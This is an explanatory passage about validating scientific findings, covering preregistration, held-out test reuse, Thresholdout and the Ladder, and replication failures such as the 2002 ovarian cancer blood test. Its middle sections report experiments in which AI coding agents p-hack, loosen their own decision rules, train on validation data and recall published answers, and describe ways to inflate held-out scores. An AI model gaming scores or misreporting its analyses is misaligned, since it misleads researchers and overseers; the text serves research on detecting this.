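*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, whose researchers had registered a main outcome in advance, only 2 (8%) did. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the success rate could have reached 56%, almost the same as before 2000.

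Psychology shows a similar gap. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for it, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

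Neither comparison isolates the effect of preregistration. Ordinary medical care improved between the two groups of heart trials, which left new treatments less room to help. Psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and more than half of the 71 were attempts to replicate earlier work. Journals also can't reject a registered report for a negative result, so part of the gap may come from studies that would otherwise have gone unpublished. A lower success rate isn't necessarily more accurate, since studies too small to detect a real effect also fail. To measure accuracy, someone would have to retest findings from studies with and without preregistration and see which held up more often.

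In September 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (2023), by John Protzko and colleagues. Four laboratories had used large samples, preregistration and open methods to establish 16 new findings, then tried to replicate their own and one another's results, with a reported success rate of 86%. The authors had stated that they preregistered their analyses, but the registered plans did not cover the analysis behind the main claim, and the editors were concerned that the authors had chosen measures after seeing data. The design also had no comparison group, because every laboratory used the same practices. The practical lesson for an overseer is to compare the registration with the report line by line.

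### How AI agents behave as analysts

Coding agents are language models that write and run their own code. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four of them simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. An analysis chosen in advance would reach significance 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The agents sometimes corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem because they also chose which tests to count after looking at the data.

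An agent may refuse an openly dishonest request to p-hack, meaning to try analyses until one gives the desired result, but do it when the request is presented as legitimate. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex reanalysed data from published studies that had found little or no effect. The agents mostly kept to standard analyses, even under pressure to find something significant. But when a prompt asked for the largest plausible estimate and described this as a responsible way to report uncertainty, they searched through many combinations of outcome, sample and adjustments for the most favourable result.

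In another experiment, the prompt changed an agent's conclusions much more than its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. They ran each agent 20 times per prompt.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs finding support | Codex runs finding support |
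|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The agent is a researcher who believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Under the third prompt, the average share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. That increase could be due to chance, and an overseer who looked only at the estimates would have noticed almost nothing.

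Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to plans that left out a decision rule. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant, compared with 8 under the third prompt. But that drop is too small to explain 16 more verdicts of support, and their counts imply that the rules also stopped constraining the verdicts. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule found support, whereas at least 6 of the 8 did under the third prompt. Three runs had loosened their criteria, and only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10. A written rule gives little protection if the agent that wrote it also decides whether the results satisfy it.

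Writing detailed plans also did not stop Claude Code from running more statistical models than it had planned. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the same study, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues report that its median plan ran to 1,090 words, compared with 151 for the human teams. Its plans implied about 20 models per run, but it ran 53 on average. The human teams also ran 1.8 times as many as they had planned.

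If only part of the analysis is fixed, the results can still vary widely. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified the quantity to estimate but let agents choose everything else. They used three datasets, four language models and five prompts, which ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to open encouragement of p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a much smaller difference.

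An AI auditor read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303. It rejected more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking prompts and just over a fifth of the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it, because many of the analyses steered toward confirmation were individually defensible.

Those experiments used weaker models than today's, but better models are not necessarily harder to steer. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave fourteen models simulated data on hospital mergers, for which the right answer was known. The models that were most accurate with a neutral prompt often shifted their conclusions most when the prompt hinted at a desired result. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can find more ways to analyse the data also has more ways to reach the answer the user wants.

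### Correcting an analysis that nobody froze

Sometimes an agent has already chosen its analysis using the only data available. Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction for this case, which relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt.

Suppose an agent reports a p-value, p, of 0.04. The overseer draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's final code on each. In some subsamples the result is at least as favourable as 0.04, and in the rest it is not. The overseer then restarts the agent on subsamples of both kinds and counts how often it chooses the same analysis again. Let a₁ be that share where the result looks favourable and a₀ the share where it does not. The corrected p-value is

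p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1−p) × a₀)

If the agent chooses the analysis again in 60% of the favourable subsamples and 25% of the others, the corrected p-value is 0.024/0.264, or about 0.09, and the finding is no longer significant. If it chooses the analysis equally often in both, the p-value stays at 0.04. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%. The method can also reveal selection that an agent does not report. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

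The correction depends on the agent returning to the same analysis fairly often, so it would probably fail for an open search through 10,000 proteins. It also requires that the agent accurately describe what it ran and that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. Rerunning the agent can also be slow. In some of the experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running its code.

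Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the whole analysis beforehand would avoid the problem, but object that it removes the flexibility that makes agents useful. This loss matters when there is only one dataset. If new test data is available, an agent can search the discovery data freely, and the overseer only needs to freeze the resulting claim.

### Where preregistration breaks down for AI

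Preregistration suits researchers who run a modest number of analyses and collect their data after registering. An AI system can run thousands of analyses before it registers one. The test is still fair if those analyses used only the discovery data, but the registration doesn't show whether any of them used the test data, which would make the test worthless.

The remedy is to run the agent in an environment that logs every computation and every file it opens. But the log would miss a search that the operators could have run earlier on another machine. Comparing the log with the operators' computing bills would expose a large hidden training run, but not a hidden search through a small table of blood measurements, which adds almost nothing to the bills. Another AI would also have to read most of the log, because at Claude Code's rate of 53 models per run, 1,000 runs would produce 53,000 models.

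The AI may also already know the test data, because developers train language models on public datasets and on papers about them. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled the published findings about one dataset instead of analysing it. Such an agent could register a "prediction" of a result that was in its training data, even if nobody intended to cheat.

To prevent this, an independent custodian can release the test data only after registration. This works best with samples collected after the model's training ended, though collecting new samples takes time and money. For an existing cohort, earlier papers may already describe much of the withheld data, and the custodian cannot withdraw data that are already public.

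Thomas and colleagues address a version of this problem in studies where a language model produces the measurements. Anyone can query a released model as often as they like before registering, so the data in effect already exist. They propose registering the study and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have queried beforehand. For the models they followed, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

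One test of this used 20 models with 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In one task, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two days had fewer calories, although neither day was lower on average. In 44 cases, a combination made the model pick the second day at least 53% of the time. With the next model, 32 of the 44 (73%) fell below 53%. A model that guessed would fall below 53% about 69% of the time, so guessing would produce a similar failure rate. Many of the 12 that passed may therefore have done so only because the threshold was low. A 59% threshold would be stricter, since a guessing model would reach it only about 4% of the time.

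Another weakness is that an AI can register a plan with almost no effort. Operators could register 100 variants of a worthless claim, at least one of which would probably pass by luck, and publicise only the successes. Posting only hashes makes this easier to hide, since nobody can tell what the unopened archives contain.

The overseer therefore needs a count of registrations to correct the threshold for multiple tests. Registries cannot supply a reliable count, because the operators could use several registries or accounts. The custodian of the test data can count more reliably, since nobody can run a test without the data. The custodian could require a registration for each release of the data and publish the total. This doesn't work for public data, and it misses teams that share a copy.

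A plan can be loose enough to fit any result. A promise to "adjust for relevant confounders and exclude poor-quality samples" rules out very little. The remedy is to register a program that takes in the test data and prints "pass" or "fail", and to have someone other than the AI's operators run it. A precise plan narrows the range of answers. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure. Before a test, an overseer could give several agents the plan and some simulated data. If the agents disagree about whether the claim passed, the plan is too loose.

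A team may have to depart from even a complete program, for example because a freezer fails or a laboratory replaces the machine that the plan specified. The team should record the change and the reason for it before the custodian releases the outcomes. If the problem is found only after that, the team can report the result with and without the change, but the overseer should give more weight to the version that follows the original plan, unless the problem has made that version meaningless.

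## Testing on held-out data, and what repeated use does to it

Once the developers have frozen the analysis, the easiest test is to run it on held-out data. Before the search begins, someone picks perhaps a fifth of the people in the study at random and sets their records aside. After the freeze, the overseer runs the program on those records once and compares its output with the diagnoses. The overseer doesn't need to know how the program works, because a pattern that arose by chance in one group of people is unlikely to recur in another.

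The test also comes with a guarantee. Accuracy is the share of cases a model classifies correctly, and its true accuracy is the share it would get right in an endless supply of cases from the same source. For one frozen model and n random test cases, the measured accuracy is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true accuracy with probability at least 1−δ. With 1,000 cases and δ at 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. With 25 people, as in Goodfire's test, it is 27 points. The formula contains nothing about the model, so a network with billions of weights gets the same guarantee as a formula with 11.

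The guarantee extends to many models if the developers fix them all in advance. For k models, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) replaces the 2 in the formula with 2k. With 10,000 models and 1,000 cases, every measured accuracy is within 8.0 points of the truth, again with 95% probability. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

### How reuse breaks the guarantee

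The guarantee fails under adaptive reuse, which means choosing the next analysis based on earlier results from the same held-out data. As an extreme example, suppose someone labels 1,000 held-out people "ill" or "healthy" by flipping a coin, so every classifier's true accuracy is 50%. An AI submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random and receives a score for each, mostly between 47% and 53%. It reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%. All of them now score at least 50%, and their average is 51.3%. The AI then combines them by majority vote.

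The combined classifier has a measured accuracy of about 79%, but it is right for only half of new people. On average, about 513 of the 1,000 votes are correct for a held-out person. This number typically varies by about 16 by chance, so the majority vote is correct for about 79% of held-out people.

The guarantee held for the original 1,000 classifiers, whose scores were all likely to be within 7.3 points of their true accuracy. The combined classifier's score is off by 29 points because the AI built that classifier from the earlier scores. The size of this error depends on the ratio of submissions to held-out cases. With only 25 held-out people, combining 25 random classifiers is enough to score about 79%.

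An analyst can make the same mistake while trying to be careful. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. The simulated analyst checked every attribute in both sets and kept only those that correlated with the label in the same direction in each. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was too high because the analyst had already used the held-out data to choose the attributes.

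One way to measure how much repeated use weakens the test is to count the answers the AI has received. Each yes-or-no answer can lead the AI to one of two next models, so after k answers it could have reached any of 2ᵏ models. The guarantee still holds if its margin is wide enough to cover all of them at once. The table gives that margin, in percentage points, for the next model the AI submits.

| Yes-or-no answers already given | 100 held-out cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
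|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 60 | 19 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 59 | 19 |

These are worst cases, and most searches do less harm. But an exact score reveals more than a yes or no. A score on 1,000 cases can take 1,001 values, so it can carry as much information as about ten yes-or-no answers.

### Limiting what the test reveals

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst question the same held-out data many times. It works as follows:

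1. The overseer keeps the held-out data and sets a threshold, such as 0.04, a noise level and a budget of failures.
2. The AI, which has the training data, submits a question, such as how accurate a certain model is. The algorithm works out the answer on both sets of data.
3. If the two answers differ by less than the threshold, give or take some random noise, the algorithm returns the training answer. The AI learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
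4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out answer with noise added and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. If an AI cannot detect individual records, it can't tailor a model to them. In the simulation with 10,000 useless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about four points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

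The proven guarantee requires far too much data for medicine. The formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 17 million held-out cases to answer 1,000 questions to within 10 points with a budget of 10 failures. Using new people for every question would take about 530,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and the looser settings in their simulation worked. A hospital with 1,000 held-out patients could use those looser settings, but it would be relying on a simulation instead of a proof.

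Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reveals less. They designed it for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard displays their scores. The Ladder stores each entrant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so the entrant doesn't learn how close the submission came. Each success also raises the score the next submission must beat, which stops an entrant from collecting thousands of tiny accidental gains.

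Blum and Hardt attacked the Ladder with random submissions like those in the coin-flip example, using 4,000 held-out labels. The Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance, while an ordinary leaderboard became steadily less accurate. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition through the Ladder, and the rankings barely changed, so honest entrants would have lost little.

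An entrant can still get around the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that someone who opens a new account for each submission never has a previous score to beat. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who keeps only the features that produced a new best score. In its example, all ten features chosen this way matched the held-out labels by chance. Operators can run thousands of copies of an AI agent, so an overseer using the Ladder has to treat all the copies as one entrant.

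The simplest version returns only "improved" or "not improved". In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) calculate its guarantee for up to 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. With 5,000 held-out cases, the seventh improved model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. With 1,000 cases, the same formula gives a margin of 10.5 points. That margin is wide but usable, and the guarantee requires no assumptions about the AI's methods or motives.

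### How much harm reuse has done in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, usually without any of these protections, and the results have held up better than theory suggests. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, and Kaggle used another part only once, for the final ranking. Entrants who had overfitted to the first part would have scored lower on the second. Some competitions drew as many as 35,000 submissions, but scores typically dropped by less than one percentage point, even among the best entries.

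The exceptions resemble medical studies in having few independent test cases. One competition had a visible test set of 90 cases. Another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Recordings from the same person resemble one another, so 4,000 of them can carry little more information than seven independent cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting, and few biomarker studies have that many.

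In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They followed the original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

The pattern of the accuracy drops is evidence against test-set reuse as the cause. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the latest models would have benefited most and so lost the most accuracy on new images. Instead, the models kept almost the same ranking, and each point of improvement on the old ImageNet images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues also got nearly the original accuracies when they used only the easiest new images. They concluded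 that the new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones.

These findings are reassuring about people working on large test sets. But Kaggle entrants knew that hidden data would decide the winner, so overfitting to the visible scores would have hurt them. An AI whose training or instructions reward the visible score doesn't have that reason to avoid overfitting.

### AI agents that optimise a score

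Bertran and colleagues tested this with agents based on Claude Opus, which built models for eight tasks, including one on gene expression. When the agents could see only their scores, they did not overfit, even after up to several hundred attempts. They did about as well when the only feedback was whether a model had improved.

Bertran and colleagues' explanation is that successful strategies are usually simple. To test this, they had a model compress each strategy into 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is enough to describe a sensible method, but too little to record the peculiarities of thousands of test cases. They then gave the compressed strategy to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the test. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result.

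When the researchers gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents often trained on the validation cases. Of the 102 models, 38 scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on untouched data. New agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce these gains. Failure to reproduce flagged all 38 overfitted models and only 6 of the other 64, so an overseer with no untouched data left could use reproduction as a check.

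Who calculates the score also matters. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 Kaggle competitions and ranked them against the human entrants. When the agents chose their own test splits and reported their own scores, they reached the 57th percentile after 24 hours and were no better after 72 hours. With a fixed test whose labels they could not see, they reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

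Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame the stalled progress on lucky splits and faulty code, rather than on overfitting, as earlier researchers had. Their evidence is that once the test was fixed, choosing the final model on data the search had never used made little difference. In one run, a bug produced perfect scores regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of the search. They warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) found some sign of overfitting in agents that design training data for other models. The agents improved steadily on the benchmarks they could see, but their gains on held-out benchmarks varied.

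We can't tell from this what would happen with a blood marker. The smallest validation set in Bertran and colleagues' main experiment had 5,000 cases, and a search with 50 held-out patients is far closer to the coin-flip example. With so few patients, an overseer should allow one test and then treat the data as used.

### When the answer was in the training data

Counting answers works only if the AI started with no knowledge of the held-out data. A language model's training data may include the test cases themselves or papers on what other researchers found in them.

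If a language model makes the predictions and was previously exposed to the test cases, it may have memorized their labels. A formula with 11 weights cannot store thousands of diagnoses, so freezing such a formula and using it to make the predictions largely removes the problem.

Published findings are harder to guard against, because they can influence which formula the AI chooses. Suppose researchers once measured 10,000 proteins, none of them related to the disease, in 200 people and reported the protein with the strongest association. An AI that has read the paper receives data on the same 200 people, searches half of it, picks that protein and tests it on the other half. Because the protein looked strong in all 200 people, it will usually look strong in each half, with a typical p-value of about 0.006 in the held-out half. The AI has followed the rules, but the original researchers had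 already used the held-out people to choose the protein.

Bertran and colleagues checked whether the agents in their experiment were recalling answers from memory, and two results suggest they were not. The agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and a new agent given no description of the strategy only matched the first attempt. The researchers accept that this doesn't rule out memorised data, and recommend testing on datasets collected after the model's training ended.

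### The dispute over Google's AI co-scientist

The same difficulty arises when people judge whether an AI has discovered something. In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had given it a question they had already answered in unpublished experiments. They study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside shells like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The question was why the same pieces turn up in many species when a phage usually infects only a few kinds of bacteria. The team had found that the DNA makes its own shell but takes tails from different phages, and that the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. In about two days, the co-scientist produced a list of hypotheses with this explanation at the top.

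The result was unpublished, but it was less suitable as a held-out answer than it seemed. In 2023 the same team had published a paper showing that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread, and New Scientist reported that the co-scientist had been given that paper. The AI still had to propose that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Penadés said that the pieces of the answer had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

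Both sides are partly right, because the system could not have looked up the full answer but started much closer to it than the first reports implied. The last step is less impressive if many other people or models would have taken it after reading the same papers, and one success cannot show how many would have. A fairer test would give the system many unpublished questions, record its failures as well as its successes, and give the same papers to a comparison group.

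The dispute is about the AI's ability, not the truth of the hypothesis, for which the evidence comes from the team's laboratory experiments. But an overseer who wants to rely on an AI's record of discoveries needs to know how much of each one was already published. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% came with any account of how the developers checked that a finding was new.

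### Splits by date and sealed data

To test on data from after the AI's training ended, the overseer has to establish that date carefully. Companies often continue training a model after its advertised cut-off, and an agent with web access has no cut-off. A paper's date is also a poor guide to the age of its data, because researchers may have described the same patients years earlier in a conference abstract or online database.

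Accuracy can also drop on newer data because the hospital has changed its equipment or begun to see different patients, so a drop does not prove memorisation. The overseer can tell these explanations apart by running a simple fixed formula, too small to have memorised anything, on both the older and the newer cases. If only the AI's score falls, memorisation is the more likely cause. If both scores fall, the patients or the measurements have probably changed.

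A custodian can also keep the data sealed, run the frozen program on it, and release only "pass" or "fail". Because each test then gives only one yes-or-no answer, the custodian can use the table above to decide when to retire a dataset. With 1,000 cases, the custodian might allow ten tests but not a hundred.

Sargsyan's software avoids reuse altogether by giving each hypothesis its own portion of the validation data, but this requires a lot of data. Dividing 1,000 people among 20 hypotheses leaves 50 for each, with a margin of error of 19 points.

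Sealing cannot protect data that are already public. One of Sargsyan's test cases used a wine dataset included in a popular programming library, so code running in the sealed environment could load the data from there without opening the protected file.

### What a clean pass leaves open

If the AI has never seen the data, the developers have frozen the formula, and the overseer tests it once on 10,000 sealed cases, the guarantee puts the measured accuracy within 1.4 points of the true accuracy. This holds only for further cases from the same source, not for cases from another hospital. Recht and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers lost at least 11 points of accuracy on new images taken from the same website and chosen by the same procedure as the originals.

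The guarantee also doesn't show whether a model has detected a disease or an artifact. In the earlier example of two hospitals, a random split gives the held-out data the same imbalance as the discovery data, so a model that recognised only the hospital would still have an AUROC of about 0.80 on the held-out data.

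## Replicating in independently collected data

Testing a pattern in an independent cohort can reveal artifacts that the held-out data share with the discovery data. The new cohort can differ in its subjects, sites, instruments and processing, so a pattern that depended on how one hospital stored its frozen samples should disappear.

A new cohort needs to be independent of the original only in the things that could have produced the artifact. A marker that actually detects storage time will replicate in another country, with different people and machines, if the hospital there also stores patients' blood longer than controls'. The original hospital could refute the marker by freezing and testing everyone's blood on the same schedule.

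### A blood test for ovarian cancer

In 2002, a team from the US National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration reported a nearly perfect blood test for ovarian cancer. Such a test could save many lives by detecting the disease early. *Serum Biomarkers Identification by Mass Spectrometry in High-Mortality Tumors* (Tessitore, Gaggiano and colleagues, 2013) reports that doctors diagnose more than 80% of patients at a late stage, when about 35% survive for five years, compared with more than 90% of those diagnosed at the earliest stage.

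The team put blood serum on a coated chip that binds certain proteins, then knocked the proteins loose with a laser. A detector timed their flight down a tube, which depends on their ratio of mass to electric charge, and recorded the signal strength at 15,154 values of that ratio. An algorithm started with 1,500 sets of 5 to 20 values and recombined the most successful sets over 250 generations. It settled on five values, and nobody knew which proteins produced the signals there.

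The algorithm had learned from 50 women with cancer and 50 without. In the test samples, it identified all 50 cancers and cleared 47 of 50 healthy women. It also labelled all 16 women with benign disease as neither healthy nor cancerous. *Lessons from controversy* (2005), an essay on the case, describes plans to sell a screening test by early 2004.

Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, call this a black box approach. They argue that because it offers no mechanism anyone could check by other means, it has to give the same results on different days, in different laboratories and on samples from different hospitals. Baggerly and Coombes are the statisticians who later reconstructed Duke's chemotherapy signatures.

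The team had posted three datasets online, with dates in their file names. The February dataset came from the original study. For the April dataset, the team ran the same blood samples on another type of chip. The August dataset used that second type of chip but came from new samples, 162 from women with cancer and 91 from women without, which a robot had prepared. Baggerly and colleagues applied the five points the team had reported for the April dataset to the August dataset, and the points did not separate the groups at all.

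Wei Zhu and colleagues at Stony Brook University seemed to do much better. In 2003, they reported that 18 points chosen in the April dataset perfectly separated cancers from controls in the August dataset, which they treated as a blinded test.

### Why the replication meant nothing

The August dataset was so easy to classify that almost any points would work. *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (Baggerly, Coombes and Morris, 2007) reports near-perfect separation with 18 randomly chosen points. According to MDedge's *Controversy Erupts Over Proteomics Studies*, random points from the same regions of the data succeeded up to 56% of the time, depending on the strength of the signals used.

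Thirteen of Zhu's 18 points had also reversed direction. At those points, whichever group had the higher signal in April, women with cancer or healthy women, had the lower signal in August. A formula kept unchanged from April would have counted those signals as evidence for the wrong group, so the perfect score probably came from a rule refitted to the August data. Zhu and colleagues later said they had not run the analysis as their paper described.

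The same protein appeared at positions that differed by more than 1% between the two datasets, although the machine was supposed to be accurate to 0.1%. The 18 points could therefore fall on different proteins in each dataset, so a real biological pattern should have been hard to replicate.

Sorace and Zhan, in *A data review and re-assessment of ovarian cancer serum proteomic profiling*, had already found that 3,591 of the 15,154 points in the August dataset differed between the groups with a p-value of one in a million or less. Two points were enough to separate the groups, and one of them was at a mass-to-charge ratio of 2.79. Even the lightest amino acid would appear at about 75, so no protein could have produced that signal. They also split the data at random into training and test sets five times, and their rules classified the test set with 100% accuracy every time. The test sets could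 not reveal the problem because they contained it too.

The likely explanation is that the team processed the two groups differently. For a related dataset from a more precise machine, the team had run all the controls before any of the cancer samples, and the machine began to fail during the later runs. The files in that dataset have the same names as the August files, which suggests that the team used the same chips for both.

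Even the success with benign disease looks doubtful. The 16 benign samples in the February dataset resembled the April samples, which the team had run on the other type of chip. Baggerly and colleagues confirmed that the posted files were the right ones. The algorithm had probably detected a change in procedure partway through the experiment.

### The team's reply

In a published commentary, the team said it had mixed cancers and controls at random on the chips, and that signals at very low masses might reflect biology that nobody yet understood. By December 2004, however, it had stated on its website that the August samples had not been randomised. The team said it had planned the running order of the related dataset and had never claimed to randomise it.

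Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues (2005) add in *Importance of communication between producers and consumers of publicly available experimental data* that the field had no standard procedures for comparing laboratories, and that critics could have avoided mistakes by consulting the people who produced the data. Two members of the team also told critics that they had deliberately changed the process between datasets and expected the results to change.

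A real pattern can fail to carry over when a laboratory changes its methods, but a test that sensitive to its methods was not ready for patients. The changes also make the perfect separation in the August dataset harder to explain. The critics did not claim that blood proteins could never reveal cancer. They praised the team for releasing its data, without which nobody could have found these problems.

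Correlogic Systems, the company developing the commercial test, called the dispute purely academic and said it was already using a different machine and different signals. Its later research had a much stronger design. In *Comprehensive Serum Profiling for the Discovery of Epithelial Ovarian Cancer Biomarkers*, Yip, Chen and colleagues (2011) studied 259 named markers in 499 patients from 11 sites. All the sites collected blood under the same protocol, and a single laboratory made all the measurements.

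### Blood collected before the diagnosis

Other researchers tested markers for ovarian cancer on blood that a large screening trial had stored before some of its volunteers developed the disease. The staff who collected the blood could not have treated the future patients differently, because nobody knew who they would be.

In *A framework for evaluating biomarkers for early detection*, Bast, Berg and colleagues tested five panels of six to eight markers on samples from 118 women who later developed ovarian cancer and 951 who did not. The laboratories did not know which samples came from which group, and the researchers had fixed the analysis plan in advance. For women diagnosed within a year, one panel, with an AUROC of 0.892, performed about as well as CA125, a protein that doctors already measured. The other four did worse than CA125 alone. A new model built from all 28 markers in the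 study did not improve on CA125 either.

Bast, Berg and colleagues tested 35 individual markers in the companion study, *Ovarian cancer biomarker performance in prostate, lung, colorectal, and ovarian cancer screening*, and CA125 was again the best. Most of the leading markers did as well in blood taken up to six months before diagnosis as they had in women already diagnosed. All of them did worse in blood taken earlier than that, which matters most for early detection.

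These studies show that markers discovered in diagnosed patients may be real and still fail at the task researchers wanted them for. They did not test the 2002 pattern itself.

### When every cohort shares the artifact

In the earlier example of a million patterns, 41 real patterns and 6 flukes survived the AI's own test and three replications. If 10,000 of the false patterns came from an artifact common to every cohort, and each had a 0.8 probability of passing any given test, about 4,100 of them (10,000 × 0.8⁴) would survive the same four tests. About 1% of the surviving patterns would then be real, compared with 87% before.

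More replications of the same kind would not help, because the artifacts pass as often as the real patterns do and would still outnumber them 100 to 1. But if some of the cohorts lack the artifact, the 10,000 patterns it produced pass only 5% of the time there.

| Replications in cohorts without the artifact | Real patterns left | Flukes left | Artifacts left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 41 | 6 | 4,096 | 1% |
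| One | 41 | 6 | 256 | 14% |
| Two | 41 | 6 | 16 | 65% |
| All three | 41 | 6 | 1 | 85% |

Overseers should therefore usually choose a replication that removes a suspected artifact over another ordinary one, even if it costs several times as much.

### The case of height

In genetics, many analyses once agreed because they shared a confounder. Starting in 2012, researchers concluded in a series of studies that natural selection had helped make northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. They used polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Scores for height rose steadily from south to north, by more than chance could explain.

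Most of the estimates came from GIANT, a consortium that combined 79 studies covering 253,288 people. Ancestry can distort such estimates. If northerners are taller partly because of their diet, any variant more common in the north will seem to add a little height. Researchers knew this and looked for confirmation elsewhere. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) reviews these attempts, which had more in common than they seemed to.

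| Supporting evidence | Why it seemed independent | What it shared |
|---|---|---|
| 4,819 people in families from the Framingham Heart Study | Brothers and sisters have the same ancestry | Researchers had picked the variants using GIANT |
| 6,307 Sardinians | New people and new estimates of each effect | Researchers had picked the variants using GIANT |
| About 17,500 pairs of siblings | New variants as well as new estimates | A software bug let differences in ancestry back in |
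| A measure of recent change in British DNA | An entirely different method | The measure itself varies from north to south |

Berg and colleagues repeated the work with UK Biobank, whose British participants are much more similar to one another in ancestry. The north–south gradient did not replicate in any of their four analyses. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, although some of them had worked on the earlier studies. With GIANT's estimates, the measure of recent change correlated with the strength of a variant's association with height (correlation 0.078, p-value about 10⁻⁶⁵). With UK Biobank's estimates, the correlation was close to zero and not significant.

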